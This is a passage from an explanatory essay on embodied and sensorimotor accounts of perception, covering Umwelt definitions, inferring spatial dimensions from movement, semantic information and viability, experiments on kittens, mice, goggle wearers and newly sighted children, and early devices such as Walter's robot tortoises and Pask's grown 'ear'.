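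Suppose a robot stands on one of four positions in a row, with a sensor that reads 1 at position 4 and 0 everywhere else. If the robot can only stay put, its world has two classes, {4} and {1, 2, 3}, and further rounds add no classes because its position never changes. Now suppose it can also step right, with a wall that stops it at position 4.

| Round | What the new set has in common | New set | Classes so far |
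|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The sensor reads 1 now | {4} | {1, 2, 3}, {4} |
| 1 | The sensor reads 1 after one step right | {3, 4} | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} |
| 2 | The sensor reads 1 after two steps right | {2, 3, 4} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |

The one-bit sensor is the same in both cases, but being able to step right doubles the number of classes. The extra distinctions come from change, which the robot need not cause itself. If it could not act and a conveyor belt carried it one place to the right at each tick, its sensor readings would still separate all four positions.

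### What the agent could know from inside

The recursion requires knowledge of how the world works, which the agent may not have. Ay and Löhr therefore compare it with a definition that uses only sensor readings. Under this definition, two world states are the same for an agent if every sequence of actions would give the same probabilities of readings starting from either state.

They show with a five-state world that the two definitions can disagree. The agent can only watch. Once the world is in state 4 or 5, it stays there, and the sensor gives 0 or 1 at random. State 1 gives one random reading and then moves, with equal chances, to state 2, which always gives 0, or state 3, which always gives 1. Both lead to state 4. The readings from state 1 are therefore a run of fair coin tosses, just as they are from state 4. The recursion separates states 1 and 4 because they lead to different states,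 but no record of readings could tell them apart.

Ay and Löhr define the Umwelt as the coarser collection, which is based on readings alone. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a mechanism that uses only these coarser distinctions can replace the workings of the world and produce the same readings. An agent could therefore have a model of its world that never fails a test but is still wrong about what lies outside. In the four-position example, the two definitions give the same result.

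Ay and Löhr also consider two extreme agents, a passive observer that cannot act and a blind actor that has no sensors. Uexküll had not said how the perception world and the effect world combine to form the Umwelt. If the Umwelt contained only the distinctions that belong to both worlds, a passive observer would have no Umwelt. If it contained those that belong to either, a blind actor would have an Umwelt made of effects that only other observers could detect. Ay and Löhr reject both results and define the Umwelt so that a passive observer has one as long as the world it observes is rich enough, and a blind actor has none. A fixed security camera watching such a world therefore has an Umwelt, although it could not see on O'Regan and Noë's account.

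Ay and Löhr do not assume that these distinctions imply conscious experience, following Uexküll's practice with the tick rather than Emmeche's definition of the Umwelt as an experienced world. They also leave open how an agent's parts would make a distinction. If one sensor responds to white things and another to sweet things, the Umwelt automatically contains "white and sweet", whether or not anything in the agent responds to the combination. The definition therefore does not require organisation, since Aristotle's two people, one tasting and the other seeing, would meet it.

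It does not require memory either. An agent's Umwelt depends on the world, the sensors and the available actions, not on what happens inside the agent. The robot in the row gets four classes even if it cannot count its steps, though it would have to count them to use the difference between positions 1 and 2. The same is true of a thermostat. Suppose the heating, if left on, warms a room by one degree an hour, and the thermostat's switch responds at 20 degrees. The switch will respond after three hours if the room starts at 17 degrees and after two if it starts at 18. The two temperatures are therefore distinct in the thermostat's Umwelt, even though its metal strip does not record the time.

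The definition is best read as describing the differences that a system could in principle register over time. These include facts such as "if I step right, the sensor will fire". An agent would need to learn such facts to anticipate anything, but the definition includes them whether or not it does. The definition also does not require that a difference matter to the system. The modeller decides what counts as a state of the world, which actions are available, how long a time step lasts and where the agent ends. Under this definition, almost any device with a working sensor has an Umwelt. To find out which differences a machine actually uses, researchers have to examine its internal workings or search for inputs that it treats alike, as they do with vision networks.

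Ay and Löhr's framework is more informative about how two agents' worlds compare. Each agent is part of the other's surroundings, so their Umwelten usually differ, and any distinctions they share must concern the world they have in common. Different distinctions may still coincide in practice. If a thermostat's "above 20 degrees" and a householder's "comfortable" were always true at the same times, one could treat them as the same distinction, though it would matter only to the householder.

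### Cancelling a change by moving

In the four-position example, the modeller already knew that the positions formed a row. In *Is There Something Out There?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) asked whether an agent that knew nothing about its own sensors or limbs could discover that it was in a space and how many dimensions that space had.

Their method builds on an idea the mathematician Henri Poincaré published in 1895. If a chair moves a metre away from someone, it looks smaller, but she can restore the earlier view by walking a metre forward. If a traffic light turns from red to green, she can't bring back the red by moving. Changes of place are the ones a perceiver can cancel by moving, so an agent could identify them without any prior notion of place by noticing which changes in its input it can undo.

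A software reimplementation, described in the Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, sets out the procedure:

1. Keep the motor commands fixed while the surroundings change. Any inputs that stay the same, such as signals from the joints, concern only the body, so the program discards them.
2. Keep the surroundings still and make many small movements. Count the independent ways in which the remaining inputs vary, and call this number p.
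3. Keep the body still while the surroundings change, and count again to get e.
4. Let both change at once, and count again to get b.
5. Calculate d = p + e − b.

The result, d, is the number of independent changes that both the body and the surroundings can produce. These are the changes that movement can cancel. The same subtraction applies to a floor and a wall. Each has two dimensions, and together they span the room's three, so they must share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension, the line where they meet.

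Suppose a robot on a straight rail watches a lamp on a parallel rail, and the lamp can slide and change colour. The robot's movements vary its camera image in one way, so p = 1. The lamp can vary the image in two ways, so e = 2. When the robot and the lamp both change, the image depends only on the lamp's colour and its position relative to the robot, so b = 2. The robot gets d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is correct because a rail has one dimension.

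In the 2003 simulation, an organism with arbitrary connections between its inputs and outputs worked out the dimension of its space in this way. In the follow-up, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues wrote that the earlier method needed unrealistically accurate measurements. They tried a more robust one on a virtual rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. To show that it worked even with many inputs and outputs, they randomly mixed the signals from the head's 90 sensors into 300 inputs and controlled its 16 motor parameters through 300 outputs.

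The program found 14 ways in which the rat could change its input. Six came from moving and turning the head, six from turning the eyes and two from controlling how much light entered each eye. It found 27 ways in which the surroundings could change the input. The surroundings consisted of nine lights that could each move in three dimensions. When the program combined the two sets of changes, it found 35. The overlap was therefore 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct number for a rigid object in three-dimensional space, which can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. The program could also produce commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands moved its parts without coordination.

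The answer depends on the agent's body as well as on the room. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2012), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head that could turn but not travel, watching three lights that moved on a sphere around it. The correct calculation was 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, because only turning could cancel the lights' movements. A flat world would also give three, because an agent there could shift in two directions and turn in one way. To tell the two cases apart, an agent would have to learn how its movements combine. Two shifts on a flat surface have the same result in either order, but turns about different axes usually do not. Philipona and colleagues reported early success in experiments to measure such combinations.

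Laflaquière and colleagues also found that the usual way of counting dimensions worked well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree and got steadily worse as the movements grew. The method relies on the set of possible inputs being flat, and larger movements bend it. They then tried a method designed for curved sets, but it never correctly counted the changes from the agent's movements alone or from both sources together. They suspected that the data varied far more in some directions than in others, and proposed that the agent adjust its movements to explore more evenly. *Discovering space* (2018) used a simulated arm to extend the approach from counting dimensions to recovering which places are neighbours and how far apart places are.

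An agent can hold itself still for the third step of the procedure, but it cannot keep the rest of the world still for the second, as the simulations did. On a busy street, it would have to wait for quiet moments or find some other way to separate its own effects from everything else.

A deeper problem is that a system can cancel some changes without moving through space. The Neurorobotics Project's documentation gives the example of a light that doubles in brightness, where half-closing the eyes can restore the earlier input. Suppose the robot on the rail has a shutter and the lamp varies in brightness instead of colour. Then p, e and b are all 2, so d is 2, although the rail still has only one dimension. The virtual rat could narrow its pupils, but its lights never changed in brightness, so this did not affect the result. The procedure therefore counts all the kinds of change that the system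 can cancel, and these are limited to changes of place only if the modeller has left out the other kinds.

The approach partly captures both organisation and anticipation. Space is a stable structure that no single input contains, and the agent finds it through what would happen if it moved. The approach does not require anything to matter to the agent. The modeller has to decide what can change and how small a variation to treat as noise, since this threshold also affects the count.

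Whether a trivial device such as a thermostat qualifies depends on whether a system must discover its space or only have one. If an open window cools a room by two degrees, a thermostat can cancel the change by turning on the heating. With the heating as its only "movement", p, e and b are all 1, so the thermostat has a one-dimensional "space" of temperature. Unlike the rat's program, it does not discover this space. Philipona and colleagues were interested in discovery, since they suggested that the brain arrives at notions such as body, space and object by trying to account for its inputs and outputs with a few parameters. Their program therefore gives an exact meaning to the stricter kind of mastery, which requires a learned model of how movement changes input.

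### Information that keeps a system going

The thermostat's temperatures and the rat's six dimensions make no difference to how the system fares. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from information that does. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how strongly two things are correlated and ignores what the correlation means. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this syntactic information, and they define semantic information as the part of it that a system needs to maintain its own existence. This is close to the enactive idea of sense-making, but it applies to any physical system.

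Their test is to scramble the correlation between a system and its environment and see what happens to the system's viability, the degree to which it still exists after a chosen time. Moving rocks at random between fields does not make them crumble sooner. A hurricane moved to an equally warm part of the ocean lasts about as long. But a bird that remembers where it hid food will probably starve if someone moves it to a random forest. The bird therefore has information that it needs, and the rock and the hurricane have hardly any.

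Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as negative entropy. Entropy measures how widely a system's possible states are spread, and is −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state. Living things can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their atoms, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in an arrangement it can survive in.

A garden awning with a wind switch is a small example. Suppose half of all days are stormy. The switch folds the awning on stormy mornings and leaves it open on calm ones, so the awning's position carries one bit of information about the weather. A timer folds every intact awning in the evening, so all intact awnings end the day in the same state. An awning left open in a storm ends up in one of 16 equally likely tangles.

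- With the switch working, no awning tears. The entropy in the evening is 0 bits.
- To scramble the correlation, open half of the awnings and fold the other half regardless of the weather. One in four will be open in a storm and tear.
- Whether an awning is torn then contributes 0.81 bits of entropy, and the choice of tangle contributes ¼ × log₂ 16 = 1 bit, making 1.81 bits in total.
- The loss of viability is therefore 1.81 bits.

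Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this loss the value of the information. They measure the amount of semantic information separately, as the least information a system can keep without losing viability. In their example, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows exactly which. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent can eat once it is within one place of the food, so it can eat immediately if the food is in the second, third or fourth place. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, this comes to about 1.37 bits, roughly 60 per cent of what it knew.

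Kolchinsky and Wolpert's calculation also merges states of the world, but for a different reason from Ay and Löhr's. It merges the three middle places because the difference between them does not affect whether the agent survives. Ay and Löhr's definition would keep those places separate, because the agent can tell them apart.

The awning and the five-place agent already have their information at the start. For information that a system acquires over time, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, which measures how much the environment's present state helps predict the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. If scrambling this flow of information reduces the system's viability, the system has what they call observed semantic information. They offer this as a definition of observation that distinguishes it from the correlations that build up whenever two physical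 things come into contact. In the terms used here, it defines sensing as registering plus relevance, which includes a bacterium following sugar but not a stone warming in the sun.

The definition also allows for mistakes. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would do better if its information were scrambled, so the information has a negative value. Unlike Dretske's account of natural functions, the definition ignores history. If lightning happened to produce a copy of a bacterium, the copy would have as much semantic information as the original in the same surroundings.

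Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition is much stricter than Ay and Löhr's, but it still admits some trivial devices. A thermostat fails because it would last just as long if its readings were unrelated to the room. The awning passes with a one-bit switch, though few people would say that it senses the wind as an animal does. An enactivist would object that the awning avoids damage but does nothing to rebuild itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can partly accept this objection, since they treat a high level of semantic information as necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient.

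The definition can apply even to a commercial image classifier. Scrambling its pictures for an hour does it no harm. But suppose viability means that the program is still running, and its owner will delete it within a year if its accuracy drops. Scrambling its pictures for a year would then get it deleted, so the correlation between its labels and the pictures would count as semantic information. The definition treats the program's dependence on a satisfied customer the same way as a bacterium's dependence on sugar.

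This verdict depends on how the modeller measures viability, and so does the verdict on a robot lawnmower. A mower that loses track of its charging dock will stop on the grass, but its parts stay in order for a long time, so its entropy hardly rises. It therefore loses almost no viability if the measure is negative entropy, but all of it if the measure is whether the mower can still move. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure, and that negative entropy does not guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They reply that viability is less arbitrary than most goals a scientist could assign, because a system almost always has to stay in existence to achieve its other goals.

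The modeller also chooses the timescale, the range of starting conditions and the boundary of the system. Remembering where its food is stored does not help a bird survive the next minute, but it helps greatly over a winter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices less subjective by searching for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information, which might also identify the agents in a physical system automatically. They leave open which of their measures to maximise, and different measures could identify different agents. The choice of boundary can change the sign of the result as well as its size. Detecting an intruder has a negative value for a worker bee that stings it and dies, but may well have a positive value for the colony.

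## Experiments on people and animals

Philipona's virtual rat worked out the dimensions of its space by moving, but that does not show that animals have to learn this way. Supporters of action-based accounts of perception usually cite a small set of experiments on kittens, on people in distorting goggles and on blind people using cameras. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, apply a distinction to these experiments that makes them easier to judge. A contextual factor changes how something happens, an enabling factor is needed for it to happen, and a constitutive factor is part of what it is. Action could therefore help a creature learn to see, be necessary for that learning, or be part of seeing itself.

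### The kitten carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in darkness until they were big enough to take part. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around a central post in a harness. A linkage passed its movements to a gondola that carried the other kitten past the same stripes. The carried kitten could move its head and legs, but its steps had no effect on what it saw.

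The sessions continued until the walking kitten stretched out its paws when someone lowered it towards a surface. This took between 9 and 63 hours of exposure. Held and Hein then tested both kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a drop on the other. The walking kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the carried kittens chose it about half the time. The carried kittens also failed to stretch out their paws or to blink at an approaching object. They passed these tests after two days of moving freely in a lit room.

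The carried kittens' eyes followed moving objects, so they were not blind. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) reports the objection that these kittens may have had the same visual experiences as their partners without having learned which movements to make in response. Every test they failed required a movement, so the results cannot rule this out.

Hein, Held and a colleague ruled out a simpler explanation, that being carried had made the kittens reluctant to move. According to Bermejo and colleagues, the experimenters let each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kitten later avoided the cliff when using the eye it had walked with, but not when using the other. The learning was also specific to the kind of movement. Kittens that had never seen their own paws could walk by sight but could not reach accurately, and Hein reports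 that kittens do not develop visually guided reaching until they can guide their walking by sight.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the carousel result. Richard Walk, who had helped invent the visual cliff, suspected that the carried kittens had paid less attention. He and his colleagues gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side of the cliff from the deep side without walking, but kittens that had similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not.

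Froese and Ortiz-Garin object that Walk's kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how those movements changed what they saw. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that action is unnecessary. But Held and Hein's carried kittens could also move their heads and eyes, and they failed the depth tests. Together, the studies suggest that walking is not necessary for learning to perceive depth, but neither shows whether a completely passive kitten could learn it.

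### Mice in a virtual corridor

*Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex for Visual Flow* (Attinger, 2018) describes a modern version of the carousel. The researchers raised mice in darkness except for six two-hour sessions, in which the mice ran on a ball inside a virtual corridor. For half of the mice, running moved the corridor. Each of the others was paired with one of these mice and saw its partner's corridor move, regardless of its own running.

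The researchers then recorded cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They occasionally froze the corridor for a second while a mouse was running. About 38 per cent of the excitatory cells responded in mice that had controlled the corridor, compared with 20 per cent in the others. When the researchers replayed the same freeze to mice that were standing still, the average response vanished in the mice that had controlled the corridor but was as large as before in the others. Both groups responded about equally when the corridor started to move.

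Growing up without control therefore left the mouse's response to moving patterns largely intact but disrupted the comparison between its running and what it saw. That comparison is close to Husserl's "if I move this way" form of anticipation. A period of normal experience restored it.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the mice without control had a further disadvantage. These mice ran at one speed while the corridor moved at another, so their movements had no regular relation to their input. It is unclear whether they needed control or only a regular relation to learn from.

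*NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* (Widmer, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) investigated when this learning happens. The researchers disabled a receptor that brain cells use to strengthen their connections. Disabling it before a mouse's first visual experience weakened the mouse's response to the frozen corridor and impaired its learning of a visual skill later in life. The same treatment did not change the response in adults with normal visual experience. The receptor is therefore an enabling factor in development, needed to set up the comparison but not to maintain it.

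### Inverting and displacing goggles

In the 1890s, the American psychologist George Stratton covered one eye and wore a lens over the other that turned the scene upside down, once for eight days. At first, he reached the wrong way for things, and the room seemed to swing when he moved his head. By the end, he moved around with little trouble, and things sometimes looked the right way up, especially when he was busy.

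Ivo Kohler later followed people in Innsbruck who wore goggles for weeks and learned to cycle and ski in them. Some said the world came to look normal, though not all at once. One wearer of left-right reversing goggles saw cars on the correct side of the road while their number plates still looked mirror-reversed.

Researchers disagree about whether sight itself adapts or only behaviour. Enactivists favour the first view. *Movement as a Somaesthetic Source of Subjectivity* recounts Noë's description of left-right goggles, in which both sides eventually return to their proper places as the wearer explores. In 1999, however, David Linden and colleagues had four volunteers wear inverting goggles for six to ten days. The volunteers soon moved accurately, but none reported that the world had turned upright. Four people are too few to refute Kohler, some of whose subjects wore goggles for much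 longer, but the result suggests that a full return to upright vision is far from automatic.

Even if wearers' vision does return to normal, the goggle experiments would show only that the direction in which things appear depends partly on learned links with movement. On the first morning, a person wearing the goggles still sees a cup, but in the wrong place.

Kohler also tested goggles that were blue on the left and yellow on the right. According to *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, his one observer wore them for two months, and after ten days the colours changed much less when he moved his eyes. They still changed when he moved his head with his eyes fixed, so the adaptation was tied to one kind of movement, like the kittens' learning. Another researcher later replicated most of these findings.

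Held used milder prisms, which shift the scene sideways. In one experiment, people looking through a prism corrected their aim if they had watched their own hand while moving it, but not if an experimenter had moved it or it had stayed still. In another, people adapted when they walked about, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair or when they drove it themselves, so being active was not enough. Bermejo and colleagues predict that people driving a wheelchair would eventually adapt, and that experienced wheelchair users would adapt sooner.

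Several other laboratories found that passive movement worked as well as active movement, and some people adapted without moving at all. A person who sees her hand to the left of where she feels it to be already has evidence of the shift, whoever moved the hand. Researchers at the time largely concluded that self-produced movement helps adaptation but is not essential.

The best evidence that action affects adult perception comes from experiments by Mark Wexler, who showed people moving patterns that were ambiguous in depth. They saw the same pattern differently depending on whether they moved their own heads, an experimenter moved them, or they turned the wheels of a chair by hand. The command to move evidently contributes to what people see. But they saw something in every condition, so in these experiments action influenced what people perceived and was not required for them to perceive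 at all.

### Tactile television

In the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a dental chair that turned a television picture into touch. A camera controlled 400 pins in the chair's back, and each pin vibrated when its part of the picture was bright. *A vision substitution system* reproduces part of their 1969 report, in which trained blind users said that the information seemed to come "from in front of the camera" and no longer from their backs. Psychologists call this effect distal attribution.

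*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) gives fuller results from the same laboratory. In one task, people had to tell apart a circle, a square and a triangle, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Correction after mistakes | Control of the camera | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Near chance after 60 trials |
| Yes | No | 60 per cent after 54 trials |
| Yes | Yes | 100 per cent in the third set of 18 trials |

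Correction alone helped, and controlling the camera helped further. Control also seemed to change what people experienced. When the camera was fixed, they described feelings on their backs, but when they moved it over the displays, they described objects in front of them. White and colleagues suggested that for people to attribute an experience to a stable outside world, it might be both necessary and sufficient that a sensor's input changes to match how they move it.

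Some of the researchers' own observations count against the stronger claims that others have based on this work. Experienced blind users quickly and accurately judged whether bars were vertical or horizontal without moving the camera, although the researchers had first assumed that people could hardly distinguish forms this way. The same users did need to scan a tilted checkerboard to tell which edge was nearer. Some sighted people described two rods on a turntable as moving in depth the first time they felt them, even though the turntable produced the movement, not the perceiver. Because these people had seen things turn all their lives, this shows only that an experienced perceiver can organise a new kind of input without controlling it.

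The users who reported distal attribution also knew that they were aiming a camera at objects, which could have influenced how they described their sensations. In *There is something out there*, Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005) therefore told their 60 participants nothing about the device, which turned the picture from a head-mounted camera into sound. Participants noticed that the sounds were linked to their movements more often than they inferred an external space or object. Mastering a link between movement and input may thus be a step towards experiencing an object out there, but it does not guarantee the experience.

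Practice may account for some of the difference. *The Unfolding Space Glove* describes a device that conveys the distance of objects through vibrations on the hand. After two hours, its users' comments showed no clear distal attribution, whereas Bach-y-Rita's early participants had trained for 20 to 40 hours. Yet most users of devices that turn pictures into touch can walk around obstacles within an hour or two, according to *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*. People can evidently use such a signal long before they feel its source as an object in space, if they ever do.

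None of these studies gave an active and a passive person the same movements as well as the same input. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to do this with 35 pairs of people. Each person held a device that vibrated according to how close an object was, and a bar joined the two devices. One person slid the bar while the other's hand moved with it, and both judged which of two objects was wider. The experiment gave no evidence that the active person had the advantage one would expect if agency were part of perceiving.

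This was a weak test of that idea. The active person had instructions to move at a constant speed, so they had little to decide. At a constant speed, a wider object also makes the device vibrate for longer, so people could compare durations without perceiving width. Several later said they had used strategies that did not rely on spatial perception.

### Belts and headphones that signal north

A compass signal gives people information that none of their senses provided before. In 2005, Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues had four people spend six weeks wearing a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north. Two described a marked change in how they experienced space, while the other two noticed much less. With so few wearers, all of whom knew what the belt was for, expectation could account for the difference.

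In 2017, Frank Schumann and Kevin O'Regan used a measure that relied less on such descriptions. Their headphones played a sound that seemed to come from the north and shifted as the listener's head turned. During a short training session, the researchers made the sound shift by too much or too little. Afterwards, listeners overestimated or underestimated how far they had turned, even with the sound off.

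The signal had altered an existing sense, the inner ear's sense of turning. This is good evidence that the brain had done more than store a rule for interpreting the sound. It does not show that people had gained a separate sense of north. Because the listeners already sensed their surroundings in other ways, it also cannot show what a system with no senses would need.

### People who gain sight late

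Project Prakash, founded by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, treats blind children and young people in India and studies how they learn to see. In 2009, Yuri Ostrovsky, Sinha and colleagues reported on three people, aged 7 to 29, who had been unable to see properly since birth. Soon after treatment, they could pick out shapes that did not overlap, but when two outlines overlapped, they took each enclosed region for a separate object. In photographs, they divided single objects into patches of different colour or brightness.

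The three people grouped the parts of a shape correctly as soon as the parts moved together. They also tended to recognise pictures of things that usually move. After 10 to 18 months, they could divide up many still pictures as well, which suggests that motion had helped them learn to use other cues.

These people could distinguish colours and brightnesses before they could organise them into objects. They therefore needed this organisation to see the overlapping shapes as two things, but they could see without it. The motion that helped them was in the display, so they did not have to produce it. However, there were only three of them, and their early difficulties may partly reflect years of poor sight rather than the state in which every infant starts.

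Some visual organisation appears without practice. In 2015, Tapan Gandhi, Sinha and colleagues found that nine children were susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion immediately after gaining sight. Matching sight with touch takes longer. In a 2011 study that Held and Sinha worked on, five newly sighted children felt an object and then tried to pick it out by sight. They were right 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The children the researchers retested improved greatly, one of them within a week.

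Infants are a useful comparison because they have little control over where they are. In *Infant Perception of Object Unity from Translatory Motion in Depth and Vertical*, Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986) showed 4-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers uncovered either a whole rod or two short pieces. Infants look longer at what is new to them, so looking longer at the pieces suggests that they had seen one rod. They looked longer at the pieces if the visible ends had moved together, including up and down or towards and away from them.

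Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) then moved the infants instead of the rod. Carrying them past a stationary rod did not lead them to see it as whole, although its image shifted. They seem to have distinguished the rod's motion from their own even when somebody else was moving them. Kellman and his colleagues thought that grouping by motion might need no learning, though 4-month-olds already have considerable visual experience.

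Human sight depends on changing input, which the eye's own movements normally supply. When experimenters cancel the effect of these movements so that an image stays still on the retina, the image fades within seconds. White and colleagues suggested that people stop noticing it because it no longer varies with their own movements. But the image also returns when experimenters flicker it or move it, so the change doesn't have to come from the viewer's own movements.

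### From animals to machines trained on recordings

A machine trained on recorded video seems more like a carried kitten than a person with a stabilised image, because it receives changing images that it does not control, as the kitten did. How far the comparison holds depends on why the carried kittens failed.

If Walk was right, the carried kittens failed because nothing held their attention. A training program does not have this problem in the same form, since it can adjust a network's weights on every clip it receives. If the kittens instead lacked practice in matching sights to steps, the finding has little bearing on an image classifier, which does not move. It matters much more for a robot, and researchers have repeated the carousel experiment with robots. But a robot could learn from a recording of its own camera images and motor commands even if another program had been controlling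 it at the time, whereas the carried kittens had no equivalent record.

Animals also learn on a biological timetable. The mice in Widmer's experiment needed a particular receptor during their first visual experience, whereas engineers can retrain a network at any time. Evolved mechanisms may also help four-month-old infants group moving parts, so their success does not show that a network could learn this grouping from a similar amount of video.

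Some developmental findings carry over to artificial systems, but researchers have to check each one. In 2024, Marin Vogelsang, Sinha and colleagues reported that removing colour from pictures made them much harder to recognise for ten children who had gained sight late, but not for children with normal sight. Newborns see colour poorly, so most children begin learning to recognise things without relying on it. The researchers then trained neural networks on grey pictures followed by coloured ones. Removing colour impaired these networks less than networks trained on colour from the start, although none of the networks had controlled a camera's movement.

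## Robots and simulated agents built as tests

An experimenter who watches a kitten learn to avoid a cliff has to infer what the learning required, because nobody can list everything that goes on inside a kitten. A robot's builder can list everything in the robot, so if it follows a light or tells a circle from a diamond, doing so requires nothing beyond what is on that list. Researchers have used this argument to test claims about perception since the late 1940s, first with wheeled machines and later also with simulated agents.

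The argument shows that certain parts are enough, but not that they are necessary, since an animal may do the same thing by quite different means. It also covers only what the machine did. Driving to its charger does not establish that a robot is hungry.

### Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter built Elmer, the robot tortoise in Emmeche's argument, and a second tortoise, Elsie, in Bristol in the late 1940s. According to Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots*, Walter wanted to know whether complex behaviour depends on how many cells a brain has or on how richly they connect. He reasoned that even two cells could work in seven ways: neither is active, only the first is, only the second is, both are active independently, the first drives the second, the second drives the first, or each drives the other.

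In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) describes the robot tortoises he built from this idea. Each had two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch under the shell), two vacuum tubes in place of nerve cells, and two motors, one for driving and one for steering. The photocell turned with the front wheel, so it always pointed the same way.

| Situation | Steering motor | Driving motor | What the tortoise did |
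|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Full speed | Half speed | Wandered in loops, scanning the room |
| Moderate light | Off | Full speed | Drove roughly towards the light |
| Bright light | Half speed | Full speed | Swerved away |
| Shell touching something | Switched between full and half speed | Switched between half and full speed | Turned and pushed until it was clear |

The hutch where the tortoises recharged contained a bright lamp. A tortoise with a full battery swerved away when it came close to the lamp. As the battery ran down, the amplifying circuit responded less strongly to light, so the lamp no longer triggered the swerve and the tortoise drove in. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes the machines dancing near the hutch until their batteries ran low.

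The tortoise's battery also powered its amplifier, so a lamp that repelled it at noon could attract it an hour later as the battery ran down. This required no battery gauge or stored rule about when to recharge. It is a weak form of relevance to the system, since the response to light varied with the charge that determined how long the machine could keep moving. The light led to the charger only because Walter had put the lamp next to it, and a tortoise would have driven just as readily into a lit hutch without a charger. But an animal's cue can also fail to match what it needs, as when Uexküll's tick drinks any liquid at the right temperature.

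The tortoises also show how easily an observer can overestimate a machine. Each had a small headlamp that was lit only while the steering motor ran. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the lamp's reflection, and this stopped the steering and turned off the lamp. Without that light, the steering restarted and the lamp came back on, so the lamp flickered and the tortoise jigged. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in attributing self-recognition to it. But the circuit fully explains the behavior, so similar behavior is poor evidence of self-recognition, even in animals.

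Some of the evidence for the tortoises' behaviour is unreliable. Holland examined a surviving newsreel and concluded that someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering to get a straight run into the hutch. Long-exposure photographs show the paths of candles the tortoises carried on their backs, but the candles were bright enough to attract a tortoise. The apparent mirror dance in one photograph may be a tortoise repeatedly approaching the candle's reflection and bumping into the glass. The circuit diagrams and two working replicas from the 1990s are better evidence of what the design could do.

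### Devices that formed their own sensors

Walter decided that his tortoises would respond to light and touch. Cariani (1998) argues that a device's sensors determine which distinctions it can make, so it gains what he calls epistemic autonomy to the extent that it can choose those distinctions itself. He divides a robot into sensors, effectors such as motors, and a mechanism that coordinates them. An ordinary learning robot changes only the coordinating mechanism. If it has a thermometer but no camera, it cannot learn to tell a red wall from a green one at the same temperature. A robot that could also change its sensors would not have this limit.

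The British cybernetician Gordon Pask built such a device in the 1950s. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* describes it as an electrochemical device that grew an "ear". It worked roughly as follows:

1. Pask passed a current between electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution, and fine metal threads grew between them.
2. A thread conducts electricity better than the solution, so it drew more current and grew further. Threads that carried little current dissolved in the acid.
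3. Pask supplied extra current when the activity at the electrodes changed in response to a sound.
4. Structures that happened to respond to sound therefore tended to grow, and others tended to disappear.

Pask reported that the device began to respond to sound after about half a day and then learned more quickly to distinguish between tones of about 50 and 100 cycles a second. He said fibres in a gap between the threads vibrated with the sound. Most of the evidence comes from his own brief reports, so it is hard to judge how well the device worked.

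In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that they had produced a sensor by accident while using artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A computer opened and closed switches between transistors, measured the output, and kept the arrangements that scored best. The score depended on the output's rhythm, not its source, so some circuits scored well without oscillating by themselves. They picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

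This could not have happened in an ordinary simulation of transistors, because a simulated circuit can pick up radio waves only if a programmer has included them. The result shows that selection can turn physical material into a detector of something its designers never considered. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* goes further by describing the radio and Pask's ear as devices that determine their own relations with the world and knowledge of it.

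"Knowledge" seems too strong a word for what the radio had, since it passed on a rhythm without using it to find out anything about the computers. Pask's ear distinguished two tones, but Pask decided that sound was worth detecting. Both devices had freedom over how to register a signal, but the signal was useful to them only for the score or current that a person had attached to it.

### Movement that does part of the perceiving

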